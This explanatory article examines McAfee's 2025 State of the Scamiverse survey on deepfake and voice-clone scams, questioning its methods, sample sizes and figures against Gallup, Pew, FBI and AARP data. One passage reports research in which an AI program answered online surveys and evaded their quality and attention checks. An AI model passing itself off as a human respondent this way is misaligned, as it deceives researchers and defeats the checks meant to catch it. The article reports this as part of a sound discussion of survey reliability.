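# McAfee's 2025 State of the Scamiverse survey on deepfake and voice-clone scams

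## What McAfee published in January 2025 and what it found

*The State of the Scamiverse* (2025) is a report on online scams and deepfakes by McAfee, which sells security software to consumers. It draws on the company's own online survey of 5,000 adults in December 2024 and its own test of 17 tools for making deepfakes. The report's best-known figure is that the average American sees 2.6 deepfake videos a day.

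McAfee, based in San Jose, California, served both businesses and consumers until July 2021, when it sold the business side to a private equity firm. That November, a group of investors agreed to buy the rest of the company. One of them, CPP Investments (2021), called it a "pure-play consumer cybersecurity leader", and another, Permira (2022), announced the completed purchase the following March. McAfee therefore surveys the same public it sells to. Alongside the report, it launched Scam Detector, a product that flags suspicious texts, emails and videos.

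The report is about two dozen pages long. It begins with the survey results, followed by an explanation of deepfakes, the test of the tools, a table of scam types and advice on protection, and ends with a two-sentence note on method. Respondents lived in the United States, Australia, India, the United Kingdom, France, Germany and Japan. Some of the report's figures come from other sources. For instance, the claimed 1,740% rise in deepfakes in North America is based on detected deepfakes. The finding that two-thirds of people worry more than ever about scams comes from a separate survey in November 2024, apparently the one of 7,128 adults that McAfee (2024) ran on deepfakes, scam messages and holiday shopping.

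### Deepfakes, voice clones and victims

McAfee defines deepfakes as highly realistic fake videos or audio recordings created with generative AI, which produces new images, sound or text. The definition covers fakes made for any purpose, including a harmless parody of a film star. A voice clone is synthetic speech that sounds like a particular person, so it is a kind of deepfake.

McAfee's use of "targeted" blurs the difference between encountering a scam, being deceived by one and losing money to one. Someone who deletes a fake delivery text has only encountered a scam, while someone who believes it may give away a password but lose no money. McAfee says the average American "is targeted by more than 14 scams every day" and that 87% of people "targeted by a scam" lost money. If the word meant the same thing in both statements, nearly every American would have lost money, so in the second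 it must mean something closer to "deceived".

### How many scams and deepfakes people say they see

Americans reported an average of 14.4 scams a day, of which 2.6 were deepfake videos. These figures come from the accompanying blog post, McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse* (2025); the report gives them as "over 14" and "nearly 3". The worldwide average is 12 scams a day in the report but 10 in the post.

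The American total adds about five scam emails a day to about three each of scam texts, scam messages on social media and deepfake videos. McAfee therefore counts every deepfake video as a scam, although it acknowledges that not all of them are. Most Americans guessed that between 25% and 75% of the deepfakes they see are scams. If those guesses are right, between 0.7 and 2 of the 2.6 deepfakes they see a day would be scams. The next edition, McAfee's *State of the Scamiverse* (2026), reported an average of three deepfakes a day and described them as "not necessarily scams".

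Americans aged 18 to 24 reported seeing 3.5 deepfake videos a day, compared with 1.2 for those over 65. Yet older people were the most likely to have seen deepfakes on Facebook, with 81% of those aged 65 and over reporting this, compared with 68% of all Americans. The platform figures are the share of people who saw any deepfakes there, so they don't depend on how many videos each person saw.

Instagram came second at 30%, followed by TikTok at 28% and X at 17%. Snapchat, WhatsApp and Telegram each had between 11% and 13%, and LinkedIn, Discord and Bluesky had 6% or less. The list omits YouTube, even though the question was about video. In a product announcement that May, McAfee (2025) reported that 59% of the deepfakes its software detected in February had come from YouTube. Detections on customers' devices and respondents' memories measure different things, but a list without YouTube cannot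 reliably rank where deepfakes appear. When McAfee included YouTube a year later, 36% of respondents named it, second to Facebook at 59%.

### Losses, distress and time

Of all respondents, 59% said that they or someone they know had been the victim of an online scam, as did 77% of those aged 18 to 24. These figures include people who only know a victim, so one victim with many friends can produce many yes answers. McAfee published no separate figure for respondents' own experience. In McAfee's later survey of 2,000 American adults, in May 2025, nearly one in three said they had themselves fallen victim to an online scam in the previous 12 months.

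McAfee reported that 33% lost over $500, 21% over $1,000, 8% over $5,000 and 4% over $10,000. Each figure includes the ones after it. It is unclear whether these are percentages of everyone the company calls targeted or only of the 87% of them who lost money. On either reading, more than six in ten of those who lost money lost $500 or less. In its press release, McAfee put the average loss at $1,471, so a minority of large losses must account for much of that average.

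In 64% of cases, the scammer got the money or information in less than an hour, and 56% of those deceived realized what was happening within that time. Resolving the problem took 1.3 months on average. Thirty-five percent said that falling for a scam had caused them moderate to significant distress, and 26% of victims fell for another scam within 12 months.

These figures cover online scams of every kind, not only those that use AI, and McAfee did not report how much of the money or the distress came from deepfakes. A reader who sees the losses a page away from the figure of 2.6 videos could easily assume a link that the survey did not measure.

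People who never lose anything to scams still spend time on them. Respondents estimated that they spend 1.6 hours a week working out whether messages are real, which McAfee multiplied by 52 to get 83 hours a year. The American figure of 94 hours a year corresponds to 1.8 hours a week, or roughly a minute for each of the 14.4 daily scams if none of that time goes to genuine messages that looked suspicious.

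### Confidence in spotting deepfakes

In the survey, 53% of respondents worldwide and 56% in the United States said they were confident they could spot a deepfake scam, while the remaining 47% and 44% said they were not. Each answer included a reason. Confident respondents said such scams were very obvious, and the others said the videos were too sophisticated. Respondents who were confident for a different reason, such as a habit of checking sources, had no obvious way to say so.

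McAfee also reported how people had identified deepfakes. The most common method, at 40%, was noticing over-the-top claims such as unrealistic discounts. Distorted products or people and suspicious website links followed at 35% each. Only 28% had noticed an unnatural tone or audio out of sync with the lips, and 17% had found the original through a reverse image search. Several of these clues concern the offer or the link, so they would expose even a scam that didn't use AI. The figures also provide little information about convincing deepfakes, because people who were fooled had no method to report.

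### The 25 scam types

Respondents said which of 25 kinds of scam they had seen, and the most common were plain messages. Fake shipping notifications claiming that a package is delayed came first at 36%, followed by fake delivery notices (34%), threats to suspend an account (29%), and special offers with links to phishing sites, which steal passwords or card details (24%). The other types, none above 23%, include fake invoices, lottery wins, bank and tech-support warnings, job offers, charity appeals, tax refunds, car warranties, and friendly texts from strangers that turn into requests for money.

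McAfee marked six of the 25 types as frequently involving deepfake video or audio. Fake news videos, which spread invented stories and ask for donations, reached 21%, and fake celebrity endorsements reached 18%, according to the blog post. Other types that depend on imitation include deepfakes of public figures promoting cryptocurrency and fake videos of someone the target knows. Abhishek Karnik, McAfee's head of threat research, described the leading types as "pretty standard" and said that deepfakes were starting to appear in many of the others. The ranking supports his description of the leading types, but his claim that deepfakes are spreading to other types rests on his own observation, because a single survey cannot show a trend.

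AI voice cloning is near the bottom of the table, at 10% to 12%. The report describes it as a scam that simulates "a loved one's voice in a video to make fake emergencies more convincing", which leaves out phone calls. Calls fall under a different item, the family emergency scam, which covers texts, videos or calls about a loved one in trouble and does not mention an artificial voice. If respondents saw these same descriptions, the survey has no separate count of cloned-voice phone calls.

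That gap is serious because McAfee uses such a call to illustrate the danger. A mother in Arizona heard what sounded like her kidnapped daughter, and the caller demanded $1 million. She learned the call was fake only after calling 911 and speaking to other mothers on her daughter's ski trip.

### The test of 17 tools

McAfee Labs, the company's research arm, tried 17 deepfake tools, some marketed as entertainment, and found that the quality "varies wildly". With the better ones, the testers used live avatars to look like Keanu Reeves, Tom Cruise and other famous actors. This cost as little as $5 and took ten minutes to set up, which is where the phrase "$5 and 10 minutes" on the report's cover comes from.

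The price does not include the hardware. McAfee noted that the tools often required a powerful computer with a good graphics card, which it expected to cost under $1,000. It argued that a few successful scams would pay for the computer, and again cited the 87% figure, as if nearly every attempt made money. A scammer's return depends on how many people ignore the message, and the survey has no figure for that.

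McAfee named none of the tools and did not report how many of the 17 produced a convincing result. The team itself judged what was convincing. McAfee described no trial in which outsiders had to tell an avatar from a real person, and no attempt to deceive a victim. The film stars the team imitated have left hours of well-lit footage, whereas the report opens with the threat of a fake "of your mom, your grandchild, your boss, or your coworker". One unnamed tester said they could imitate "my best friend", but the report gives no further detail. The test is decent evidence that a passable moving likeness of a celebrity had become cheap to make. It does not show whether a relative on a video call would believe a likeness of someone they know well.

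### The 2023 voice-cloning survey

A separate 2023 McAfee study, *Beware the Artificial Impostor*, reported that one in four adults had experienced an AI voice scam, a figure often cited alongside the 2025 report. The market research company MSI-ACI emailed invitations between April 13 and 19, and 7,054 adults completed the questionnaire, about 1,000 in each of the same seven countries.

McAfee asked respondents whether "you or someone you know" had experienced an AI voice scam. Ten percent said it had happened to them and 15% said it had happened to someone they know, which adds up to one in four. In India, 20% reported it for themselves and 27% for someone they know, compared with 14% and 18% in the United States and 8% and 16% in the United Kingdom. The worldwide figures match a simple average of the seven countries, and without India the one in four would fall to about 22%. More respondents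 had never heard of such scams (36%) than reported any experience of them.

"It happened to me" also does not mean that the scam worked. One testimonial that McAfee printed reads, "It happened to me but I never fell for it." McAfee took the testimonials from readers' comments on a web page of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, not from the survey, and credited the source. It reused two of the phrases in the 2025 report, including one about a caller who sounded "just like my granddaughter", but wrote there that people had reported them to the company.

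The 2023 study reported that 77% of victims lost money, more than a third of them over $1,000. If "victims" means the 10% who reported their own experience, then nearly 8% of all adults surveyed had lost money to a cloned voice. That is hard to believe, because McAfee described the fraud as a new threat first observed in early 2023. The 77% probably refers to a smaller group who had been fooled, but McAfee did not give that group's size.

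The 2025 survey does not update any of this. The 2023 question covered AI voice scams in general and included acquaintances, while the 2025 item was one of 25 in a list and described a voice in a video. McAfee's 2026 edition changed the definition again, counting imitations of celebrities as well as relatives, and reported that one in ten Americans had experienced a voice-clone scam. The American figure for 2023 was 14%, but because the definitions differ so much, the fall to 10% is not evidence that these scams have become rarer.

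## How the survey was done and what its answers can show

The two-sentence note on method at the end of McAfee's report gives the online survey's topic, its month, the number of adults surveyed and the seven countries covered. It does not name the firm that did the fieldwork or explain how that firm found respondents. It also omits the number of respondents in each country, the wording of the questions, any margin of error, and whether McAfee weighted the answers (counted some people more than others so that the sample matches the population).

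The wording matters most for the deepfake count. Someone who counts every AI-generated clip will give a much higher number than someone who counts only fake videos of real people, and nobody outside McAfee knows which kind respondents were asked to count.

McAfee has disclosed more about other surveys. For its 2023 voice-cloning study, it named the research company and gave the approximate sample per country. For its March 2026 travel survey, it said that 1,000 of the 6,000 respondents in six countries lived in the United States, which fits an equal split between countries.

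### Opt-in panels and probability surveys

An opt-in panel is a pool of people who signed up to take surveys, often for small rewards. Nobody can calculate a given adult's chance of being in it. In a probability survey, the organizers pick people at random and invite them to take part. Pew Research Center (2025), an American polling organization, used a randomly recruited panel for its own study of scams. It explained that this gives nearly all US adults a chance of selection, and it interviewed some respondents by telephone.

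McAfee has not disclosed which kind of sample it used. Because it surveyed seven countries online, it most likely recruited respondents from opt-in panels. People who join such panels probably spend more time online than the average adult, so they would see more scams and deepfakes. Weighting by age and sex would not remove that difference.

In a probability survey, the organizers can calculate how far chance alone might have moved a result. Consumer Reports' *2026 Consumer Cyber Readiness Report* (2026) drew on 4,682 adults from a random panel and had a margin of error of 1.91 percentage points. A simple random sample of that size would have a margin of about 1.4 points. Most of such a difference usually comes from weighting, which makes even a good survey less precise than a simple random sample of the same size.

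Researchers who run opt-in surveys can still disclose their methods. Houtti, Roy and colleagues (2024), in *A Survey of Scam Exposure, Victimization, Types, Vectors, and Reporting*, questioned 8,369 people in 12 countries through about 55 commercial panel providers. They published the sample size for each country, from 504 in Belgium to 782 in South Korea, along with the weighting factors and the questions. One question separated people whom scammers had targeted unsuccessfully from those who had lost money, a distinction that McAfee's use of "targeted" blurs. On average, 15% of internet users in a country had lost money to scams in the past year.

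### How small the groups may be

The worldwide sample of 5,000 is large, but the best-known figures describe Americans or Americans of a certain age. If McAfee divided its sample equally among countries, each would have about 714 respondents, and if 12% of the Americans were aged 18 to 24, that group would have about 86 people.

For a percentage near 50%, the margin of error of a simple random sample is roughly 98 divided by the square root of the number of people. That gives 3.7 points for the 714 Americans and 10.6 points for the 86 young adults. Even if McAfee had chosen them at random, a result of 50% among the young Americans could reflect a true value anywhere from 39% to 61%. Any bias from the panel would add to this uncertainty.

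Averages are even easier to distort. If one of the 86 reported seeing 100 deepfakes a day, that answer alone would add about 1.2 to the group's average, as much as McAfee's whole average for Americans over 65. McAfee reported averages of 3.5 deepfakes a day for the youngest adults and 1.2 for the oldest. The youngest may well see more, since young people watch more online video, but the size of the gap could depend on very few people.

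### The bases of the percentages

When McAfee says 87% of "targeted" people lost money, it probably means 87% of those who had fallen for a scam, not of everyone who received one. McAfee did not publish how many people had fallen for one, but the group should be no larger than the 59% of respondents who said they or someone they know had been a victim.

The report is inconsistent about which group the 33% who lost $500 or more belong to. On the highlights page it is "people", in the summary it is those who fall victim, and in the main text it is the cases in which someone lost money. The table shows what each version would imply if 1,500 of the 5,000 respondents (30%) had fallen for a scam. The 1,500 is an assumption, because McAfee did not publish the actual number.

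| Base of the 33% | People in the base | People who lost $500 or more | Share of all respondents |
|---|---|---|---|
| All respondents | 5,000 | 1,650 | 33% |
| Those who fell for a scam | 1,500 | 495 | 9.9% |
| Those who lost money (87% of the 1,500) | 1,305 | 431 | 8.6% |

Under this assumption the top row is impossible, because more people would have lost $500 than had fallen for a scam at all. The other two rows are close together, so the choice between them matters little. But a reader who takes the highlights page literally will believe that large losses are more than three times as common as they are under the other two readings.

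The same page has a similar mistake about speed. McAfee wrote that scammers took an hour or less "in 64% of survey respondents", but only 59% of respondents reported any victim, themselves included. The main text applies the 64% to cases instead, which makes sense.

McAfee describes the 59% figure in three different ways. In the report, it covers people worldwide, with no time limit. In the press release, it covers Americans over the last 12 months. In the blog post, it is the share who know a victim, leaving out respondents' own experience. The American and worldwide results could both have been 59%, but a question about the past year would not normally give the same answer as one about a lifetime.

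### Deepfakes in the scam total

The total of 14.4 scams a day includes harmless deepfake videos. If 25% to 75% of the 2.6 daily deepfakes are scams, as most Americans guessed, removing the harmless ones lowers the total to between 12.5 and 13.8.

Some scams may also have been counted twice. A fraudulent deepfake advertisement on Facebook is both a deepfake video and a scam on social media, so a respondent could reasonably have included it in both answers. If that happened with every fraudulent deepfake, the total would fall to 11.8, the number of scam emails, texts and social media messages alone. The correction is small for scams as a whole, but it can remove between a quarter and three quarters of the deepfake figure. McAfee's blog post, however, described the 2.6 videos as "sophisticated scams designed to separate people from their money".

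McAfee did not explain why the worldwide average is 12 scams a day in the report and 10 in the post. Leaving deepfakes out of the lower number would produce a gap of about this size, but that explanation is only a guess.

### Why losses and daily counts are hard to measure

Many people receive scam messages, but few lose large sums, which makes losses hard to estimate. In *Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys* (2011), Microsoft researchers Florêncio and Herley showed that when a small part of the population bears most of the losses, even a perfectly random sample contains only a few of those people, and the average depends on which ones it includes.

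Mistakes make this worse because they don't cancel out. Nobody can report a loss below zero, but an exaggerated or mistyped loss can be any size. Florêncio and Herley illustrated this with surveys of sexual behavior, in which men report three to nine times as many female partners as women report male partners. In a closed population with equal numbers of men and women, the averages must be the same. A small fraction of men who claim very high numbers accounts for most of the difference.

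In a 2006 survey of about 5,000 people, the FTC discarded two implausible answers about identity theft. Keeping them would have added $37.3 billion to the national estimate, roughly tripling it.

McAfee's average loss of $1,471 has the same weakness. In the press release, McAfee reported that 4% of Americans who fall for a scam lose over $10,000. If both figures are based on the same group of victims, that 4% accounts for at least $400 of the average, or more than a quarter. With 714 Americans in the sample and 30% of them victims, the 4% would be about nine people.

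Florêncio and Herley recommended discarding estimates that come without a median, the value that half of the answers fall below. McAfee didn't publish one, but most losses worldwide were $500 or less, so the median is at most $500. If the same is true of the group behind the $1,471 average, that average is at least 2.9 times the median. The ratio for household wealth in the United States is about four, and Florêncio and Herley argued that a survey needs extra samples of the people at the top when the ratio is that high.

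"Sex, Lies and Cyber-crime Surveys" concluded that "no faith whatever" can be placed in the surveys it examined. That verdict applies less to McAfee's daily counts, because most people can give some answer about scam messages, so the averages rest on many more respondents than loss estimates do. McAfee also did not scale up its respondents' losses to a national total. But people rarely keep a tally of suspicious texts, and a guess of 50 a day raises the average much more than a guess of zero lowers it.

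### False answers and automated ones

When an event is rare, a few careless or dishonest respondents can outnumber the people it happened to. If 1% of the population has had an experience and another 1% falsely claims it, half of the yes answers are false, and a larger sample does not reduce that share.

Pew Research Center found in 2020 that 4% to 7% of respondents in widely used opt-in survey sources were bogus, meaning they did not answer in good faith. These respondents tended to choose positive answers rather than answer at random, which could inflate the figures for the rarer of the 25 scam types in McAfee's list. If, in the worst case, 4% to 7% of McAfee's respondents ticked every item, the share reporting AI voice cloning would fall from 10% to between 3% and 6% of genuine respondents, while the share reporting fake shipping notices would fall only from 36% to between 31% and 33%.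 Bogus answers could therefore distort the figures for the most common scams much less than those for the rarest, which include several of the deepfake scams.

Young adults' answers are a particular concern. In Pew Research Center's *Online opt-in polls can produce misleading results* (2024), 12% of opt-in respondents under 30 said they were licensed to operate a nuclear submarine, when the true share rounds to zero. In a separate comparison, Pew asked 16 yes-or-no questions on unrelated topics, and young opt-in respondents were significantly more likely than others to answer yes to ten or more. McAfee's youngest group also had the highest rates, with 77% saying that they or someone they know had been a victim. Some of that may be real and some may come from a habit of saying yes, and the two can't be told apart without a check question.

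Screening does not reliably solve the problem. Pew Research Center's *No Easy Fix for Bogus Respondents in Online Opt-In Polls* (2026) tested three methods. One, matching respondents against voter files, made the estimates worse because it removed real people.

Software can now fill in questionnaires as well. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that gave coherent answers and evaded the usual quality checks. It passed 99.8% of attention checks, according to 404 Media's *A Researcher Made an AI That Completely Breaks the Online Surveys*. Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026) replied that Westwood's paper and two later ones overstate the case and mix up distinct risks, although they agree that AI could pose challenges for surveys. One of these critics works for Prolific, which supplies online respondents,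 and another used to advise it.

Westwood showed that a program can pass as a survey respondent, but did not show that many do. Nothing indicates that programs answered McAfee's questions in December 2024, and careless people are the more likely source of error. The risk of programs answering is greater for later editions of the survey.

### The 2026 edition

McAfee repeated the survey in November 2025 with 7,592 adults in the same seven countries. The method note in the 2026 edition is longer, but it still omits recruitment, weighting, the sample size for each country and question wording. If the sample were split equally among the countries, it would include about 1,085 Americans.

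They reported an average of 14 scam messages and three deepfakes a day. One in ten said they had experienced a voice-clone scam, and 33% said they had lost money to a scam, $1,160 on average. Several apparent changes from the first survey could come from the questions rather than from events:

- **Scams per day.** The earlier total of 14.4 included deepfakes. If the new total of 14 does not, the right comparison is with 11.8, and scam messages rose by almost a fifth instead of staying level. McAfee wrote in the report that the 14 also cover phone calls and QR codes, but in its January 2026 press release McAfee listed only texts, emails and social media.
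- **Losing money.** The 87% in the first edition and the 33% in the second have different bases, so they do not show a fall.
- **Average loss.** The drop from $1,471 to $1,160 is $311 per person. If about 358 Americans in the sample had lost money, two extra losses of some $56,000 each would erase it.
- **Confidence.** The share of Americans who were not confident about spotting a deepfake scam fell from 44% to 35%. The first survey attached a reason to each answer, and a new question without reasons, or with a middle option, could produce that change by itself.

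McAfee's own comparison over time is weaker than any of these. McAfee compared the 82% of Americans who are now more cautious about unknown senders with 43% of respondents in 2024. In the Indian version, it compared 82% of Indians with the same 43%, so at least one of the two comparisons is between a single country and a different group.

The new results also conflict in places. Only 76% of Americans said they had ever experienced or encountered an online scam, yet the average is 14 a day. If the other 24% receive none, the rest must receive more than 18 a day. More likely, some respondents took "experienced" to mean being deceived.

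The figures on QR codes are even harder to reconcile. In the report, one in ten Americans had encountered a suspicious code and 18% of those had landed on a dangerous page, which comes to about 2% of Americans. In the release, 68% had scanned a code in the past three months and 18% had landed on a suspicious page. That is about 12% of everyone if the 18% refers only to people who had scanned a code, or 18% if it refers to all respondents.

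McAfee's 33% is about twice the share of Americans who had lost money in two probability surveys from 2026. Consumer Reports found 17%, including people who later got their money back, and AP-NORC's *Fifty-eight percent of adults report receiving scam attempts daily* (2026) found the same share. *Americans are inundated with suspected scams* (Thomson-DeVeaux, 2026) reports a figure closer to McAfee's from the AP-NORC survey, but the three in ten it gives had lost either money or personal information. McAfee's higher figure could be explained by a looser question or by a sample of people who spend more time online.

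### The September 2026 survey

In September 2026, McAfee published a survey of scams in all 50 states, which Seipel (2026) presented on the company's blog. According to Mental Floss's *The Most Common Scams in Every State, Mapped* (2026), McAfee questioned 5,000 Americans and analyzed their answers alongside scam texts from May to July. That is about seven times as many Americans as the 2025 edition would have included if its sample had been split equally among countries.

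Small samples are again a problem for individual states, however. If respondents were divided equally, each state would have 100, with a margin of error of almost ten points at best. If they were divided by population, Wyoming would have eight or nine. Account verification and alert scams came first in 17 states, in a ranking that excludes investment and cryptocurrency scams. Where the leading types are only a few points apart, chance could determine which one appears on the map.

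### What the survey can still tell us

McAfee's daily averages for Americans changed little between the two editions, from 14.4 to 14 scams and from 2.6 to three deepfakes. If a few extreme answers determined the averages, they should have jumped from one sample to the next. Florêncio and Herley described such jumps in the FTC's estimates of identity theft, which went from $47 billion in 2004 to $15.6 billion in 2006 and $54 billion in 2008. McAfee's averages are therefore probably not an accident of one sample, but they may still be too high, since the same kind of panel would produce the same bias twice.

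A survey also reaches people who never file a complaint. Houtti and colleagues found that, across countries, an average of half the people exposed to a scam had not reported it to anyone, and they cited an FTC estimate that the agency hears of only 10% to 12% of scams. Records also leave out nearly all the messages that people delete, which make up most of what McAfee counted.

Surveys can miss victims too. Houtti and colleagues cited studies in which only about half of people known to have been defrauded admitted it when researchers asked. Because some victims hide the fraud out of shame and others exaggerate their losses, a survey can find too few victims and still overstate the average loss.

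## What complaint records, a national sample and listening tests show

Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026) covers many of the same topics as McAfee's survey, but uses a random sample and a stricter definition of a victim. Gallup surveyed 5,173 American adults in January and February 2026 and counted a scam only if it had deceived someone into losing money. Gallup excluded identity theft and fraudulent card charges unless the scammer had personally tricked the victim.

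Six percent of respondents said they had personally lost money to a scam in 2025, with a margin of error of at most 1.6 percentage points. That corresponds to about 15 million people. Another 4% said someone else in their household had lost money to a scam that year, and 24% said they had lost money to one at some time in their adult life.

The Stop Scams Alliance brought together the study's funders: JPMorganChase, the FINRA Investor Education Foundation, the American Bankers Association Foundation, AT&T, Checkr.org, Feedzai, Match Group, Meta, Navy Federal Credit Union, Netcraft, Somos and an industry working group on messaging abuse. Some sell fraud protection, and others run the banks, networks and platforms that scammers use. Like McAfee, they have an interest in the subject, but Gallup published its main questions, its margins of error and the calculation behind its loss estimate.

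### Six percent or one in three

In McAfee's May 2025 survey, nearly one in three Americans said they had fallen victim to an online scam in the previous 12 months. That is about five times Gallup's figure for 2025 and higher than its figure for people's entire adult lives.

McAfee's and Gallup's questions differ, but nobody outside McAfee can tell by how much because the company did not publish its wording. McAfee may have counted people who gave away a password but lost no money, whom Gallup excluded. An opt-in panel could also have raised McAfee's figure.

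*Online Scams and Attacks in America Today* (Gottfried, Park and Anderson, 2025) reports a figure close to McAfee's. In this Pew Research Center survey of 9,397 randomly recruited adults, 32% of respondents had experienced at least one of six kinds of incident in the past year. But the six include hacked accounts and fraudulent card charges, which can happen without anyone deceiving the victim.

| Survey | What counts | Period | Share of US adults |
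|---|---|---|---|
| McAfee, May 2025 | Fell victim to an online scam | 12 months | Nearly 1 in 3 |
| Gottfried and colleagues, April 2025 | Any of six online scams or attacks | Past year | 32% |
| Gottfried and colleagues, April 2025 | Lost money to an online scam or attack | Ever | 21% |
| Gallup, early 2026 | Personally deceived into losing money | 2025 | 6% |
| Gallup, early 2026 | Personally deceived into losing money | Adult life | 24% |

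Gallup's 6% may be too low. In the survey by Gottfried and colleagues, 36% had at some time bought something online that never arrived or was counterfeit, and had received no refund. Yet only 21% said they had ever lost money to an online scam or attack. Many people evidently did not count such purchases as scams when asked a general question. Gallup also asked a general question, about being "deceived by a scammer", so it probably missed some of these losses. Even so, nearly one in three is believable for a single year only if "victim" includes many people besides those whom a scammer tricked out of money.

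The two random samples also only partly support McAfee's finding that young adults are the most affected. 26% of adults under 30 told Pew they had lost money, compared with 15% of those 65 and older, but Gallup found similar rates across age groups for 2025.

### Messages per day

Gallup found that 41% of adults encountered an attempted scam at least once a day through at least one channel. Most adults did not encounter one daily through any single channel, so McAfee's average of 14.4 scams a day seems unlikely to describe a typical person's experience.

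Gottfried and colleagues asked about each channel separately. In their survey, 28% of adults reported getting scam emails daily, 20% scam texts and 11% scam messages on social media. McAfee's averages were about five emails, three texts and three social media messages a day. For Pew's sample to average three scam texts a day, the 20% who get them daily would need to receive about 13 each per day, even if everyone else received as many as their answers allow. By the same calculation, those who get scam emails daily would need about 17 a day, and those who get scam social media messages daily would need about 25.

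Some people may well receive that many. Pew also asked only about messages seeking personal information, so an advertisement for fake goods might not have counted. But if McAfee's averages are right, a heavily targeted minority receives most of the scams.

McAfee's 2025 total is too low in one respect, because it leaves out phone calls. Thirty-one percent of Pew's respondents said they received scam calls every day, a larger share than reported daily scam attempts through any other channel.

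### Money lost

The surveys roughly agree on typical losses. The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, and more than six in ten of McAfee's respondents who lost money lost $500 or less.

McAfee's average loss of $1,471 is well below Gallup's $5,578, and below Gallup's entire 95% confidence interval of $2,487 to $10,072. Gallup asked only about each household's most expensive scam of the year, which raises the average. Gallup's average is 11 times its median, a much wider gap than the one that led Florêncio and Herley to call for extra samples. Gallup estimates national losses at $68 billion, with an interval from $33 billion to $114 billion.

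### How many scams involve AI

Gallup asked the 472 people whose households had lost money to a scam whether it included AI or a deepfake. Twelve percent, or about 57 people, said yes. The margin of error is about 3.4 points for a result of 12% and 5.2 points for a result near 50%. Respondents judged for themselves, and Gallup cautioned that victims may find AI hard to detect.

Since one in ten adults lived in a household that lost money, about 1.2% of adults described a costly scam that they believed involved AI. McAfee's 2026 edition reported that one in ten Americans had experienced a voice-clone scam. Both figures can be true, because McAfee's includes failed attempts and has no one-year limit. But anyone who reads McAfee's 10% as the share of people who lost money will overestimate that share many times over.

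### Complaints to the FBI

The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026) counts 1,008,597 complaints to the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) in 2025, with losses of $20.9 billion. Of these, 22,364 complaints (2.2%) were "AI related", with losses of $893 million (4.3% of all losses). The bureau had not published a count of AI-related complaints before, according to KTVU's *FBI report adds AI-enabled scams for the first time* (2026).

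The label means only that the information in the complaint "contains a reference to artificial intelligence". The FBI's analysts review complaints "as appropriate" and add descriptive data, but the definition does not require proof that a scammer used AI. It would include a complaint about a fake fund that promised profits from AI trading, even if a person wrote every message, but would miss one from a victim who did not realize a voice was cloned. The label also covers chatbot text, so the total is not a count of deepfakes.

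Most of the money lost in AI-related complaints went to investment scams, which account for 4,356 of the complaints and $632 million of the losses. The average loss is about $39,900 for AI-related complaints, compared with $20,700 for all complaints. Without investment scams, the averages are about $14,500 and $13,100. The average loss is therefore higher for AI-related complaints mainly because a larger share of them concern investments, and there is little reason to think from these figures that AI itself doubles what a victim loses.

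The FBI noted that losses to all investment scams exceeded $8 billion, and inferred from this that many victims do not realize how far AI is involved. That may be true, but the difference between this total and the losses reported as involving AI does not show it. Scammers ran investment frauds long before they had AI, and some of the remaining losses must come from scams that did not use it.

Fake emergencies involving relatives, the kind of scam McAfee used to illustrate voice cloning, account for a very small share of recorded losses. The FBI put losses to these "distress" scams at just over $5 million. It is unclear whether all of them involved AI, but even if they did, they would account for about 0.6% of AI-related losses.

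People aged 60 and over filed 14% of the AI-related complaints but reported 39% of the losses, about $352 million. In McAfee's survey, by contrast, the youngest respondents reported seeing the most deepfakes. Both findings can be true, since older people usually have more savings to lose.

### What never reaches the authorities

Only 13% of the scams in Gallup's survey reached the FTC or federal law enforcement, while 55% of victims told their bank. Among those who reported to no one, 75% said the victim had not expected a report to help get the money back, and 58% mentioned being unsure where to report.

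Complaint files overrepresent large losses and omit almost all small ones. Victims reported 3% of losses under $125 to federal agencies, 11% of those from $125 to $1,999, and 20% of those of $2,000 or more. In September 2025, a surgeon in California found a deepfake of himself on Facebook selling a $50 "miracle" cream, which some of his patients bought. If those patients reported losses at the same rate as Gallup's respondents, about one in 30 of their purchases would appear in federal records.

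Underreporting does not fully explain the FBI's small AI count. Gallup's figures suggest that 15 million people lost money, 12% of the scams involved AI and 7% were reported to federal law enforcement, which would mean about 127,000 AI-related reports. The FBI labeled fewer than a fifth as many. The calculation is rough because the 7% comes from only about 33 people, and some of the reports may have gone to other agencies. But the gap probably also reflects how each organization collected its data. Gallup asked directly about AI, whereas the FBI counts a complaint only if AI comes up in it. Some of Gallup's respondents may have guessed that AI was involved, and some of the FBI's complainants may not have thought to mention it.

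Because complaints miss so many cases, estimates scaled up from them can be very large. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) uses the FBI's investment complaints to estimate that there were about 1.24 million victims in 2025 of deepfake-enabled "pig butchering", in which a scammer wins someone's trust over time before proposing a fake investment. That is about 285 times the number of AI-related investment complaints. The paper says it is impossible to tell exactly how many of the complaints meet its criteria, so the estimate is scaled up from an uncertain number.

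### Reports to AARP and the Better Business Bureau

Microsoft researchers analyzed 531,000 fraud reports made to AARP, which represents older Americans and runs a fraud helpline, and the Better Business Bureau, which collects scam reports online. Scams that victims identified as AI-enabled rose 20-fold between 2023 and 2025, according to AARP's *AI Scams Are on the Rise. Detecting Them Is Next to Impossible* (2026).

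AARP's article does not give the number of AI-enabled reports in either year, so the 20-fold rise could mean 10 reports growing to 200 or 1,000 growing to 20,000. Victims also heard much more about AI over those two years, and may have become more likely to mention it when a message was unusually fluent or a voice sounded odd. AI-enabled scams have probably increased, given how cheap the tools have become, but nobody can separate that increase from growing awareness in data that depend on victims' own descriptions.

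The same analysis is more informative about who scammers pretend to be. Half of the scams reported to AARP's helpline in 2025 involved impostors. In about 20,400 of these scams, the impostor posed as a business or government body, and in just 700 as a family member, with or without AI. Grandparents who receive fake emergency calls would be likely to contact a helpline for older people, so the low number is some evidence that such calls are relatively uncommon. It agrees with McAfee's own ranking, in which delivery notices and account warnings came far ahead of cloned voices.

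### Detections on customers' devices

Unlike surveys and complaint records, security software can record deepfakes that people never notice. McAfee traced 59% of its detections in February 2025 to YouTube, which was not on its survey's list of platforms, and reported a similar pattern in March.

These data, known as telemetry, come only from people who have installed McAfee's product, and only from the places where it can scan. They also don't show the content's purpose, because the software looks for AI-generated content and would flag a harmless parody as readily as a fraudulent advertisement. YouTube's share may largely reflect how much video people watch there.

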